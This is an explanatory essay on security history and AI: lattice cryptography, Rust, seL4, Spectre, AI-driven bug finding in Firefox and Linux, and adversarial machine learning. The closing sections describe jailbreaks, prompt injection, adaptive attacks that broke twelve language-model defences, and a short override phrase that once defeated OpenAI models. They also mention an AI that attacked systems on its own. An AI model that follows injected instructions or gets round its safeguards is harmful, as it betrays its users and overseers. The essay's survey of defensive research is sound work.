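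In November 2026 Anthropic announced a theoretical quantum attack on *structured lattices*, the mathematics behind two of NIST's new standards. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by academic and industry cryptographers, said that the new attack needs vastly more computation against the actual standards than older attacks, which are already infeasible. The attack does show that larger versions of those standards would add less protection than people had believed. It exploits the regular structure that makes the standards fast, and Anthropic found no improved attack on slower, unstructured lattices.

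CIRG advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards and to consider hybrids, which combine schemes based on different mathematics so that an attacker has to break both. Google and Cloudflare had used hybrids when they tested SIKE on real web traffic in 2019, so the 2022 attack alone would not be enough to decrypt that traffic. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a cryptographer at MIT, told NPR in *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) that people with the most powerful tools should be encouraged to attack cryptography, because nothing else would make us trust it more.

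Symmetric encryption is thus the mature part. Post-quantum cryptography has good methods for finding its mistakes, and it is still finding them.

### How a language removes a class of flaw

Nobody can discard the billions of lines of software written in C and C++ the way cryptographers can discard a cipher that fails. These languages don't guarantee *memory safety*, the property that a program can't read or write memory it hasn't been given. The best-known violation is the buffer overflow. Another is *use after free*, in which a program keeps using memory it has released, which an attacker may have since filled with other data.

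For decades programmers mainly tried to find these mistakes one at a time, and it is easy to overlook a dangerous one. In *25 Years in Application Security*, Shostack (2022) recalls spending a few days in 1997 on whether an attacker could exploit a program that frees the same memory twice. He couldn't see how, but attackers later found a way.

A memory-safe language prevents the mistake whether or not anyone has thought of an exploit. Java and similar languages do it with a *garbage collector*, which runs alongside the program and reclaims memory that nothing uses any more. This costs some speed and makes timing unpredictable, so programmers kept C for operating systems. Rust, whose first stable version came out in 2015, does most of the work before the program runs:

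- Every piece of data has exactly one owner, and the program frees the memory when the owner is finished with it.
- Other parts of the program may borrow the data, but the compiler rejects the program if a borrower could outlast the owner.
- While one borrower may change the data, nobody else may use it.
- Where the compiler can't tell in advance whether an item number falls within a list, it adds a check that runs each time.

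Google began writing new parts of Android, its phone operating system, in Rust and left most of the old code alone. The OpenBSD study had found that old code gets safer as people repair it, so most of the danger was in new code. By late 2022 Android had about 1.5 million lines of Rust, and Google's *Memory Safe Languages in Android 13* (2022) reported that nobody had found a memory-safety vulnerability in them.

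Google counted 223 memory-safety vulnerabilities across Android in 2019 and fewer than 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025). Over the same years, their share of all Android vulnerabilities fell from 76 to 24 percent (The Tech Tribune, *Android Moves to Rust; Cuts Memory Vulnerabilities by 68%*). *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) puts the share for 2025 below 20 percent, compared with an industry norm of about 70 percent.

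The number of flaws found depends on how hard people look, but here the share fell along with the number. If researchers had just lost interest in Android, they would probably have found fewer flaws of every kind, and the share would have stayed about the same.

Vander Stoep also reported that Android's C and C++ code has had about 1,000 memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines, while its 5 million lines of Rust have had one, which Google caught before release. At the C and C++ rate, that much code would have had about 5,000. The comparison somewhat overstates Rust's advantage, because people have had less time to search the newer code. But if the Rust code were as flawed as the C and C++ code, finding even 1 percent of its vulnerabilities would have turned up about 50.

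The one exception was a buffer overflow in a program that decodes images. It came from an *unsafe block*, a marked section where the programmer may do things the compiler can't check, such as access hardware directly. About 4 percent of Android's Rust is in such blocks. Android's memory allocator had placed inaccessible zones next to large stretches of memory, so the overflow would have crashed the program before an attacker could use it.

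Google's engineers also had a reason of their own to switch to Rust. They had to undo medium and large changes in Rust about a quarter as often as similar changes in C++, and reviewers spent 25 percent less time on Rust changes. Rust saves its users work, unlike the secure systems of the 1980s, and that may persuade more people to adopt it than security arguments do.

However, more than four-fifths of Android's reported vulnerabilities now have other causes. Rust won't stop a programmer from giving the wrong person access to a file. Shostack expects most systems to still be running kernels written in C in the late 2040s, because today's main kernels were all in use in 1996.

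### A kernel with a proof

In 1972 the Air Force study asked for a security kernel small enough for people to analyse completely. A research group in Sydney, now called Trustworthy Systems, eventually built one, seL4. It is a *microkernel*, which does only the jobs that need full control of the machine, such as dividing up memory, passing messages between programs and controlling who may access what. Everything else, including disk and screen drivers, runs outside it as ordinary programs.

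The group used *formal verification*, a mathematical proof that a program meets a written specification. They wrote an abstract description of what the kernel should do in response to every request, and a more detailed one of how it should do it. They then proved that every step the C code can take matches a step that the descriptions allow. A proof-checking program called Isabelle checked each line of the proof. The proof rules out buffer overflows, crashes and endless loops in the verified code, because the specification permits none of them. According to the seL4 project's history, the group finished the proof on 29 July 2009.

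The proof covered 7,500 of the kernel's 8,700 lines of C. It left out the 600 lines of assembly language and the code that starts the machine. The proof was 200,000 lines long, about 27 for each line of verified code. Design, programming and proof took about 25 person-years, including research and tool development that a second project would not have to repeat. Linux has about 40 million lines, and programmers change it every day. At the same rate of 300 lines per person-year, it would take more than 130,000 person-years.

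A kernel can match its specification and still be insecure if the specification allows the wrong things. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues report further proofs that seL4 enforces its access rules and controls how information flows between programs. They also proved that the finished machine code matches the meaning of the C code, so a compiler could not insert the trap door that worried Karger and Schell without being detected.

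In 2015 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had hired attackers test an unmanned Boeing helicopter called Little Bird, whose mission computer ran on seL4. DARPA gave them six weeks and control of the part of the computer that ran Linux. They failed to break out of that part and reach anything that mattered to the flight. One team's failure is limited evidence, but this was a much harder test than the ones Schell's teams passed in the 1970s.

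AI may also make proofs easier to produce. Metz writes in *AI has not cracked encryption yet, but it is getting closer* that Google researchers recently used the company's AI to prove the security of the protocol behind the Signal messaging app.

### Going around the strong part

Attackers rarely break a strong cipher directly. Cloudflare's *No, AI did not break post-quantum cryptography* (2023) gives the example of a keypad on a gate where only the 0, 1, 5 and 8 have worn paint. If the code has four digits, a visitor needs to try at most 24 combinations instead of 10,000. Such clues are called *side channels*.

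AES had a serious weakness to timing attacks. Computers keep recently used data in a small, fast memory called a *cache*, so a table lookup takes slightly longer when the entry isn't there. The entries AES looks up depend on the key. NIST's judges had considered side channels but thought table lookups were safe from timing attacks. Mouha notes that an attacker who can measure the delays may recover the key from a vulnerable program in minutes, whereas brute force would take longer than the universe has existed. Intel later built AES into its processors, largely to remove these timing differences.

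The Spectre attacks, which researchers announced in January 2018, use the same clue against almost any program. Processors save time by guessing what a program will do next and starting on it early. Suppose a program looks up items in a list and correctly checks that each item number is within the list. An attacker can get around the check as follows:

1. The attacker asks for many valid items, so the processor comes to expect that the check will pass.
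2. The attacker asks for an item far outside the list, at the place in memory where a secret byte is stored.
3. The processor guesses that the check will pass, reads the secret byte, and uses it to pick one of 256 entries in another table.
4. The processor finds that the guess was wrong and discards the result, but the entry it picked is still in the cache.
5. The attacker times how long it takes to read each of the 256 entries. The fast one reveals the byte.

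The program has no bug, and its check is the kind that a memory-safe language adds. The seL4 proofs didn't help either, because their model of the hardware assumes that the processor runs one instruction at a time and that nobody measures how long it takes. The proofs are still correct for that model. This is a clear example of Herley and van Oorschot's warning that proofs depend on their assumptions. Makers of processors and operating systems limited the damage with patches, some of which slowed computers down, but researchers kept finding new variants.

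Attackers can also steal keys. The Heartbleed bug of 2014 was a missing length check in OpenSSL, a library that many websites used for encryption. It let anyone on the internet read parts of those websites' memory, which sometimes included their secret keys. Encryption also doesn't help when users include the wrong person in a conversation. In March 2025 senior American officials discussed air strikes on Yemen in a Signal group. The encryption worked, as far as anyone knows, but one of the officials had accidentally added a journalist to the group.

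### What the successes share

All of the successes depend on something small that rarely changes. AES is a few operations repeated ten times, and NIST made no technical changes when it updated the standard in 2023. The verified part of seL4 has less code than many phone apps. Rust's compiler is large, but its ownership and borrowing rules are few, and they apply to any program however often it changes. This is probably why memory safety has spread further than formal verification, which needs new proofs when the code changes.

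They also rest on an exact statement of what the adversary may do. Cryptographers specify, for example, how many messages the attacker can choose and how many steps the attacker can compute. In the usual setting, the best attack on AES with a 256-bit key takes about 2²⁵⁴ steps. If the attacker also sees messages encrypted under several keys related in a way the attacker chose, Mouha lists an attack that takes about 2¹⁰⁰. Because this weakness is well known, engineers generate keys at random, so the faster attack doesn't apply. Lowe found his flaw in the Needham-Schroeder protocol where the 1989 analysis had not specified what the adversary could do.

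Public attack before use mattered most in cryptography. SIKE and HAWK failed despite being small and precisely defined, but they failed while they were still candidates. Rust and seL4 had no comparable contest. They rely more on a compiler or a proof checker that rejects whole classes of mistakes, though their code is also public, so outsiders can study it.

Finally, the defence makes far more work for the attacker than for the defender. The clearest case is adding a bit to an encryption key. A compiler or a proof that rules out a whole class of bugs also does far better than a defender who removes them one at a time. An ordinary office network has none of these advantages. It changes every week, nobody can list everything an intruder might do to its staff, and criminals usually test it only once it is in use.

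These successes took a long time, although the dates depend on what counts as the beginning.

| Case | Someone states the aim | A usable method exists | Demanding users trust it | Years in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric encryption | 1973: the US government asks for a public cipher | 2001: AES | 2003: the NSA allows AES for top-secret data | 30 |
| Memory safety in operating systems | 1980: Hoare's Turing lecture | 2015: first stable Rust | 2021: Android accepts Rust | 41 |
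| Verified kernel | 1972: the Air Force study | 2009: the seL4 proof | 2015: the Little Bird test | 43 |

Banks relied on DES from the late 1970s, so a stricter reader could shorten the 30 years to about five and count AES as a replacement. Multics also had many of the protections in the second row by the 1970s, but they made it slower and less convenient, which the makers of later systems would not accept. In every row, most of the time passed before anyone had a method that was both strong and practical. Once one existed, demanding users adopted it within two to six years.

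## Will AI bug finding exhaust the supply of software flaws?

A defender may need billions of hours of searching to remove nearly all the flaws in a large program, far more than any company can pay people to do. In 2026, AI models became good enough to do some of that searching, and a few defenders began to say they could win.

### 271 flaws in one browser

The boldest claim came from Mozilla, the maker of Firefox. In early 2026 Anthropic used its model Claude Opus 4.6 to search Firefox's code and sent Mozilla 112 reports in two weeks. Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) reports that Mozilla fixed more than 100 bugs as a result, 22 of them security flaws. Mozilla then tried an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 vulnerabilities found by the newer model.

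Programmers had good reason to be suspicious of such numbers. Until a few months earlier, most AI bug reports were plausible nonsense that took seconds to generate and hours to refute. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* explains how the engineers filtered them out:

1. They gave the model one part of the code, told it that there was a bug there, and asked for a test that would trigger it.
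2. The model ran its test on a special build of Firefox that detects memory errors as they happen. A crash with such an error was strong evidence of a real flaw.
3. A second model reviewed the first one's findings, a step described in Techzine's *Mozilla: AI-powered bug detection produces very few false positives*.
4. Engineers removed duplicates, judged how serious each flaw was, and wrote and tested a fix.

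Of the 271 flaws, Mozilla rated 180 high, 80 moderate and 11 low. A high rating means that ordinary browsing, such as visiting a web page, could trigger the flaw. Mozilla bases the rating on symptoms such as memory errors and rarely builds an exploit to check, so a high rating doesn't mean that anyone has a working exploit. Firefox also runs each website in a restricted process called a *sandbox*, so an attacker usually has to combine several flaws. Mozilla reserves its top rating, critical, for flaws that are already public or in use by attackers. None of the 271 received it, so they weren't zero-days in the usual sense, although many headlines called them that.

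Some of the bugs were 15 or 20 years old. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in total in April, compared with 258 in all of 2025, according to Security.NL's *Mozilla dichtte mede dankzij AI vorige maand ruim vierhonderd Firefox-lekken*. More than 100 people contributed code.

Outside researchers had escaped Firefox's sandbox several times by the same general route, and Mozilla had responded by redesigning that part of the browser instead of fixing each case. According to the logs, the model tried that route many times without success.

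### What "finite" would have to mean

Mozilla concluded that "the defects are finite" and that defenders will soon be able to find them all. It argues that attackers had an advantage because only scarce human experts could find certain bugs, and an attacker could spend months looking for just one. Mozilla has seen no kind of bug that people can find and Mythos Preview can't, and it says an elite researcher could have found every bug it has seen from the model. It doubts that Firefox contains a large number of stranger flaws, because programmers built it in modules that people can understand.

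Any program of fixed size has a finite number of bugs, but there may be a million of them. By the search formula used earlier, how close a defender comes to finding them all depends on how long the defender searches, T, compared with the average time it takes to find a particular bug, M.

AI helps the defender by making each hour of searching more effective, but attackers can use it too. In the earlier example, there are a million bugs, each with an M of a billion hours. The defender searches for 10 million hours, then an attacker searches for 1,000. The table shows what happens if both sides get a tool that multiplies the effectiveness of every hour.

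| Speed-up from the tool | Bugs left after the defender's search | Bugs the attacker expects to find |
|---|---|---|
| None | 990,000 | 1 |
| 10 times | 905,000 | 9 |
| 100 times | 368,000 | 37 |
| 500 times | 6,700 | 3 |
| 1,000 times | 45 | 0.05 |

A moderately better tool helps the attacker, because the defender still leaves most of the bugs in place and those bugs are now easier to find. In this example, the defender is better off than before anyone had the tool only if it speeds up bug finding by a factor of more than about 650.

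So Mozilla is right only if its search lasts several times as long as M, even for the hardest bugs an attacker might find. The search also has to find those bugs before attackers do, and remove bugs faster than programmers add them.

The last condition means fixes may never stop. Suppose new code adds 100 flaws a month. If the defender finds half of all the flaws present each month, the number left settles at 100, or at 11 if the defender finds 90 percent. Either way, the defender keeps fixing 100 flaws a month, so a steady stream of fixes doesn't necessarily mean the search is failing. Mozilla acknowledged in May that it hadn't yet found all of Firefox's old bugs. It planned to have models check each change as programmers submit it, which should catch more of the new bugs.

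### Is the yield falling?

By autumn Firefox was still receiving far more security fixes than in 2025, but perhaps fewer than in April. Firefox 159, released on 27 October, fixed 167 vulnerabilities, 108 of them rated high, according to Tamindir's *Firefox 159'da 167 Açık Kapandı, 41'ini OpenAI Bildirdi* (2026). Firefox 160 fixed more than 100 two weeks later, according to Mynavi News' *「Firefox 160」を試す* (2026). Firefox 161 fixed another 110 on 24 November, according to International Business Times' *Mozilla Releases Firefox 161 With Per-Site VPN Rules, One-Click Fire Button* (2026).

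Comparing these figures takes care because Mozilla changed how it counts bugs. It used to group the memory flaws that its own staff found, so three CVEs in Firefox 150 covered 316 bugs. Now each bug gets its own entry. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) warn in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that CVE counts alone are not a reliable measure of security. But April's total of 423 was a count of individual bugs, so it is roughly comparable with the newer figures.

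The two main releases in November fixed a little over 210 flaws, about half of April's total. Applying the formula to this decline requires assuming that Mozilla searched equally hard throughout, that all the bugs were equally hard to find and that nobody added new ones. None of these assumptions is quite true, but under them each month's search would find about 10 percent of the remaining flaws. Firefox would then have about 2,000 left, and monthly fixes would return to their 2025 level in late 2028. The counts also vary a lot between releases. Antipov (2026), in *Mozilla насчитала 76 уязвимостей в Firefox и почти половину назвала критическими*, reported only 76 at the end of September. Outsiders can't tell whether the bugs are becoming scarce or the search has slowed without knowing how many hours Mozilla searched.

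Firefox 159 also suggests that the supply is not nearly gone. OpenAI reported 41 of its 167 flaws, all 41 rated high, and an AI agent called Codex Security found 34 of those. The list for Firefox 158, two weeks earlier, credited none to that agent. Codex Security found these flaws even though Mozilla had already been scanning its code with other models for more than half a year.

The Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, shows even less sign of running out of flaws. WeLiveSecurity's *Black Hat USA 2026* (2026) describes a talk by Yan Shoshitaishvili of Arizona State University, whose students searched the kernel with older GPT models and found about 300 vulnerabilities. Anthropic's Mythos Preview had reportedly found 479. The students then organised their models' work more like Anthropic's and found about 600. After training the models on known vulnerabilities,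 they found about 1,000. A search that finds fewer and fewer flaws may therefore have reached the limits of its method while many flaws remain.

The overlap between two searches is a better guide than either total. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by tagging some, releasing them and seeing how many tagged ones turn up in a second catch. If 400 of Mythos Preview's 479 flaws were also among the students' 1,000, the kernel would have had about

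479 × 1,000 / 400 ≈ 1,200

flaws within reach of such methods. If only 50 were on both lists, the estimate would be about 9,600. Even this would probably be too low, because similar models tend to find the same easy bugs and miss the same hard ones.

Smaller programs may be closer to running out of bugs. SecurityWeek reported that Mythos Preview found only one vulnerability in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, and that experts disagreed about what this meant. Curl is much smaller than a browser, and people had already searched it heavily. The formula predicts that bugs would run out first in programs like this.

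### More flaws published, and more attacks

Across the software industry, the number of published flaws is still rising quickly. Epoch AI (2026), a research organisation, counted high- and critical-severity CVEs from 21 major organisations, including Microsoft, Google and the Linux project. These organisations published about 1,550 in June 2026 and 2,500 in July, compared with a monthly record of about 490 before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April. Anthropic claims that Project Glasswing, its effort to find flaws in important software with that model, has identified more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of similar severity, but outsiders can't check the unpublished ones.

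Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) examines how many flaws attackers exploited. New CVEs rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. According to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026), the group saw attackers exploit only 0.23 percent of the flaws disclosed during the year.

The tiny share of published flaws that attackers use is weak reassurance, because it falls whenever somebody publishes many harmless flaws. Victims are affected by the number of flaws that attackers use. That number was 141 in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, so the monthly average rose by about two-thirds. Both counts include only flaws whose use in attacks somebody noticed.

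The count of disclosures has errors in both directions. Automated numbering inflates it. IlSoftware.it's *L'AI sta raddoppiando le falle software scoperte* mentions roughly 5,000 Linux kernel CVEs numbered this way, and Google saw no exploited zero-day among them. ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026) points out that cloud companies often repair flaws in their own services without publishing anything, which lowers the count. The number of flaws that Google rated high-risk is probably a better guide, and it rose from 131 in January to 350 in August.

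Most of the growth in attacks seems to have come from flaws that were already public. Zero-days rose more slowly, from an average of 8 a month in 2025 to 11 in 2026, although *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports a jump to 22 in August. Google's researchers think attackers may be using AI to study patches and announcements, in which case defenders' discoveries would be helping attackers find flaws to exploit. For example, an AI research agent found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-support software. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of disclosure, and five more groups were doing so within a week. Google considers such cases an early indicator, not yet a trend.

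Attackers have also started to automate the search for flaws. In November, Google described the first attack it had seen in which an AI system found and exploited flaws without human intervention, according to Rediff's *Google Detects First AI-Led Autonomous Cyberattack* (2026).

### A fix that nobody has installed

The search formula treats a bug as gone once the defender has found it. In practice, the bug remains on every machine until its owner installs the fix, and publishing the fix reveals where the bug was. Linux creator Linus Torvalds said kernel developers used to be able to fix a flaw quietly, and most of the time nobody would work out what it was. But he said somebody had recently published an analysis of one such fix within three hours, according to *AI eyes scanning for bugs create a worrisome Linux security trend*.

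Owners are much slower. Organisations take an average of 243 days to patch a vulnerability, according to *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past* (Healey, 2026). If fixes arrived at random with that average, about 98 percent of affected systems would still be open after four days, when the first group attacked BeyondTrust's customers. Careful owners install the most urgent patches first, so the true share for a famous flaw should be lower. But owners have more to patch, as Microsoft's monthly release grew from 169 vulnerabilities in April to 622 in July, according to WeLiveSecurity's figures. Owners who install patches without testing them may also break other software.

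This is why Schneier attached a condition when he endorsed Mozilla's optimism. In *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026), he agreed that the technology favours defenders, provided that they can write patches and get them to users quickly. Firefox meets this condition unusually well because it normally updates itself, it now has a release every two weeks, and Mozilla keeps the details of fixed bugs private until most users have the new version. By contrast, an old hospital scanner or a home router may never get a patch.

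Somebody also has to write the patches, and volunteers maintain much of the code the internet depends on. On the code-sharing site GitHub, reported vulnerabilities quadrupled in the first three months of 2026 compared with the previous 90 days, and the number of people reporting them more than doubled, according to Cyber Daily's *AI revolution?* (2026). Shoshitaishvili's students found kernel flaws faster than they could write them up with proposed fixes. Executives at large companies told Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, that they expected to reassign thousands of engineers for months to deal with what AI finds, according to Jacobs's *Mozilla uses Anthropic's Mythos to uncover 271 bugs in Firefox 150*. Many volunteer maintainers have neither access to the best models nor time to act on the models' reports.

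Meanwhile, programmers are using AI to write new code. Mozilla concedes in a footnote that this could make programs too complex for people to understand, and that bugs could grow more complex at least as fast as the tools for finding them improve. The concession is serious because Mozilla's case for a finite supply of bugs depends on people being able to reason about Firefox. New kinds of products also bring flaws. Google counted more than 1,500 vulnerabilities in AI-related software in the first eight months of 2026, half of them in programs that coordinate AI agents. Whether or not AI wrote it, this software adds to the amount of code that somebody has to search.

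Developers can run the same tools on new code before they release it. DeSouza, who runs Google's security products, expects this to make code harder to exploit than ever, but he calls the transition a "critical window of risk" (deSouza, 2026, *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*).

### Healey's years of hell

Healey, who had judged in 2025 that defenders were gaining on several measures, expects that window to last for years. In July 2026 he compared the near future to 2003, when the Slammer worm spread so widely that the investment bank where he worked cut itself off from the internet for a week. Attackers at that time hardly needed to trick anyone, because almost every computer had the same holes. He thinks AI will bring those conditions back while owners struggle to patch tens of thousands of newly discovered flaws. All the old flaws may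 eventually be found and fixed, he thinks, but only after "years of hell". In the table of faster tools, too, attackers gain first and defenders later.

The later gains would also be uneven. Healey expects AI defence to protect mainly the richest organisations and the customers of the largest technology companies. It would leave out many factory control systems, medical devices, satellites and home routers. Countries without their own leading AI companies might have to rely on American or Chinese ones to defend their power grids and hospitals, and a government could cut off that protection.

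Healey thinks deception may become more important again if defenders remove nearly all the flaws. A patch can't stop an employee from giving a password to a convincing caller.

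## Did machine learning repeat the history of computer security?

Attackers can deceive machine-learning models, not only employees. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues described how an image classifier, a model that names what a picture shows, gives wrong answers when someone changes the picture very slightly. Researchers call these altered inputs *adversarial examples*. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, showed one in his 2024 talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. A model classified a photograph of a tabby cat correctly with 88 percent confidence, but classified a nearly identical copy as guacamole with 99 percent confidence.

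*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) calls an image x′ an adversarial example if it is close to a real image x by some measure of distance, but the model does not give it the true label of x. The most common test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small images of ten kinds of thing, such as cats, ships and trucks. Each colour value runs from 0 to 255, and the attacker may change it by at most 8. A model's *robust accuracy* is the share of images it still labels correctly when an attacker can alter them within that limit.

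The defence that has lasted best is *adversarial training*. Ordinary training adjusts a model's internal settings, θ, to make its average error L as small as possible on pictures x with labels y. Adversarial training first looks for the small change δ that does the most harm to each picture, and trains the model on the altered version:

min_θ E[ max_{|δ| ≤ ε} L(θ; x + δ, y) ]

Here E is the average over the training pictures and ε is the limit on how much the attacker can change a picture. The maximum inside the brackets is the worst case, which engineers have to consider when there is an adversary, but it covers only small changes.

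### Testing by someone who knows the defence

Testing a new defence only with attacks that beat older ones reveals very little about its security. Testers therefore need to use *adaptive attacks*, which they design with knowledge of the defence they are trying to beat.

Athalye and colleagues tested nine defences from the 2018 meeting of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven made the standard attacks fail without making the model much better at recognising altered pictures. The researchers defeated six of these completely, cutting accuracy to between 0 and 9 percent, and one partly, leaving it with 55 percent. The other two defences used adversarial training. One, by Aleksander Mądry and colleagues, kept 47 percent accuracy, consistent with its designers' claims. The other kept only 15 percent, even against smaller changes to the pictures.

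Hardly any designers tested their defences with adaptive attacks in 2017, but nearly all did by 2020. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined thirteen more defences from leading conferences and defeated all of them. Many of the designers had reused an attack built for an earlier defence without adjusting it to their own. Most of the thirteen defences added no robustness. Tramèr and colleagues had picked them to illustrate different ideas, so the results can't be used to estimate a failure rate for the whole field.

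### Twelve defences for language models

By 2025 much of the worry had shifted to *large language models*, the systems behind chatbots. In a *jailbreak*, a user gets the model to break its maker's rules, for example by explaining how to make a weapon. In a *prompt injection*, someone hides instructions in text that the model reads for a user, such as an email or web page, and the model follows them.

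*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve defences against these attacks, and all twelve failed. The original papers for most of these defences had reported that attacks almost never succeeded.

| Kind of defence | Defences tested | How often adaptive attacks succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions that remind the model of its task or its rules | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Over 95% for all three. Old attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the first two |
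| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100%. MetaSecAlign's designers had reported 2% |
| A separate filter that looks for attacks | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | 71% for PIGuard, over 90% for the rest |
| A check that relies on something the attacker doesn't know | Data Sentinel, MELON | Every case for Data Sentinel. 76% for MELON, or 95% if the attacker knew how it worked |

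More than 500 people also took part in an attack contest. On a set of cases that both the contestants and an automated search attempted, the search succeeded on 69 percent and the contestants collectively succeeded on all of them.

Nasr and colleagues judged that defences for language models were tested less well in 2025 than image defences had been a decade earlier. Many designers had gone back to testing against a fixed list of old attacks, a practice image researchers had learned to avoid. If a mature safety field retains what it learns from failures, machine learning did badly, because researchers failed to apply lessons that were only a few years old and often came from their own community.

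The study set a demanding standard for defences by testing whether attackers with plenty of computing power could break them, however much effort it took. A filter that takes a day of computing to break won't stop a government, but it may stop a casual attacker, and Nasr and colleagues agree that filters are worth having for that reason. Carlini co-wrote all three studies, so they aren't fully independent. But in 2020 every group of defenders who replied agreed that the attacks on their work succeeded.

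### Carlini's warning to alignment researchers

In 2024, Carlini introduced himself to an audience of mostly people who work on alignment as "the ghost of Christmas yet to come". He said his own field had written more than 9,000 papers in ten years and made very limited progress on one small problem. He showed them a defence that a top security conference had published that year. When he changed one character in the designers' own test, the model's accuracy fell from 92 to 5 percent.

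He also looked at the best work, because bad papers are easy to find. In 2020, the highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 seemed to be rising almost linearly and would have reached about 90 percent by 2024 at that rate, but it levelled off.

Carlini thought that alignment researchers had a harder job than researchers who defend image classifiers. An image defence has a clear goal, which is to make the model give an altered picture its original label. But nobody knows how to write a mathematical function that equals 1 whenever a model explains how to build a bomb and 0 otherwise. Carlini also said he could find out in two days whether an image defence worked, and he doubted that anyone could do that for a language model. He allowed, though, that text might be easier to defend than images, because there are far fewer possible inputs.

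Automated attacks broke most of the twelve defences in the 2025 study, which partly answers his worry about checking. But if those attacks had failed, nobody could have been confident that the defences were sound.

He was concerned with accidental failures as well as malicious users. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, he argues that if someone trying to make a model deceive its user can't do it, the model won't do it by chance. This is a good reason to test with adversaries even where none exist, provided the testers search well enough to find the failures that could happen by chance. He advised against any alignment plan that requires solving adversarial examples first.

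### What has improved

The record on CIFAR-10 has risen a little since. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) raised it from 71 to 74 percent in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. Bunzel (2026) reports in *VanillaBench* that the best CIFAR-10 score on RobustBench, a public ranking that tests every model against the same strong attacks, is 75.28 percent. On ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in 1,000 categories, the best model scores 62.12 percent, even though the attacker may change each colour value only half as much. The newest models in the ranking date from 2024.

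Mądry's defence kept 47 percent accuracy in 2018 on a roughly comparable test, so the best score rose by about 28 points in six years. The remaining gap is also smaller than it looks. Bartoldson and colleagues trained models of many sizes and predicted from the results that robust accuracy would level off near 90 percent. People did no better in a small study, where they disagreed with the official label on about one altered picture in ten because the attack had changed the picture so much that the label no longer fitted. Carlini had said that any five-year-old could solve this problem, but this seems not quite true. If 90 percent is the real ceiling, the best model was 43 points below it in 2018 and is 15 points below it now.

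Gaining those last 15 points would take a great deal of computation. Each step of adversarial training already takes about nine times as much as an ordinary one, because it has to search for a harmful change to every picture. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that reaching the human level with current methods would take about 10³⁰ calculations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips. They concluded that the field needs better methods, since larger models alone won't be enough.

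Robustness also makes models worse at their ordinary work. The most robust CIFAR-10 model labels 93.6 percent of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 99.5 percent for the best ordinary model, so it makes 64 mistakes in every thousand pictures instead of 5. On ImageNet, the accuracies are 78.8 and 91.0 percent. Bunzel compared 186 robust models with ordinary ones and found that none matched the best ordinary model, a gap that papers on robustness rarely report. A company that doesn't expect an attack has little reason to accept so many extra mistakes, just as few buyers in the 1980s wanted a secure computer that was less convenient.

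Researchers can prove that no very small change to a particular picture will alter a model's answer. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, reported that the best method could give a correct answer with such a guarantee for 77.8 percent of ImageNet pictures. When the permitted change was three times as large, though still invisible to people, the figure fell to 54.6 percent. These proofs have the usual weakness of covering only what they specify. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), a survey, describes adaptive attacks that succeeded against defences of this kind too.

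Attackers have to work harder than they used to. According to FAR.AI, attacks on the better image models need more sophisticated methods or larger changes. There is some sign of this with chatbots too. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Oberman and colleagues, 2025) reports that for 22 months, until July 2024, anyone could override developers' instructions to OpenAI's leading models with one four-word phrase. OpenAI then introduced a defence that ranks developers' instructions above users', so attackers had to find other phrases, which they soon did.

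### Why prompt injection is hard to fix

People often compare prompt injection to *SQL injection*, an old attack on websites. A vulnerable site inserts a visitor's text directly into a database command, so a malicious visitor can type something that the database runs as a command. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command.

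In December 2025 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that this remedy doesn't carry over to language models. A language model receives its instructions and the text it is working on as a single stream, and predicts what comes next. The NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* argues that filters, special training and markings that label some text as data all try to impose a distinction between instructions and data that the technology doesn't have. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* quotes the NCSC's conclusion that prompt injection attacks "may never be totally mitigated".

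The agency prefers to think of a model as a "confusable deputy", an assistant with real authority that an outsider may trick into misusing it. It advises developers to assume that the trick will sometimes work and to limit the harm. For example, an assistant that can read a user's email but can't send anything without the user's approval is much less useful to a thief, but it is also less useful to the user. The Record reports that the person who proposed one solution admitted it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents", meaning models that act on their own.

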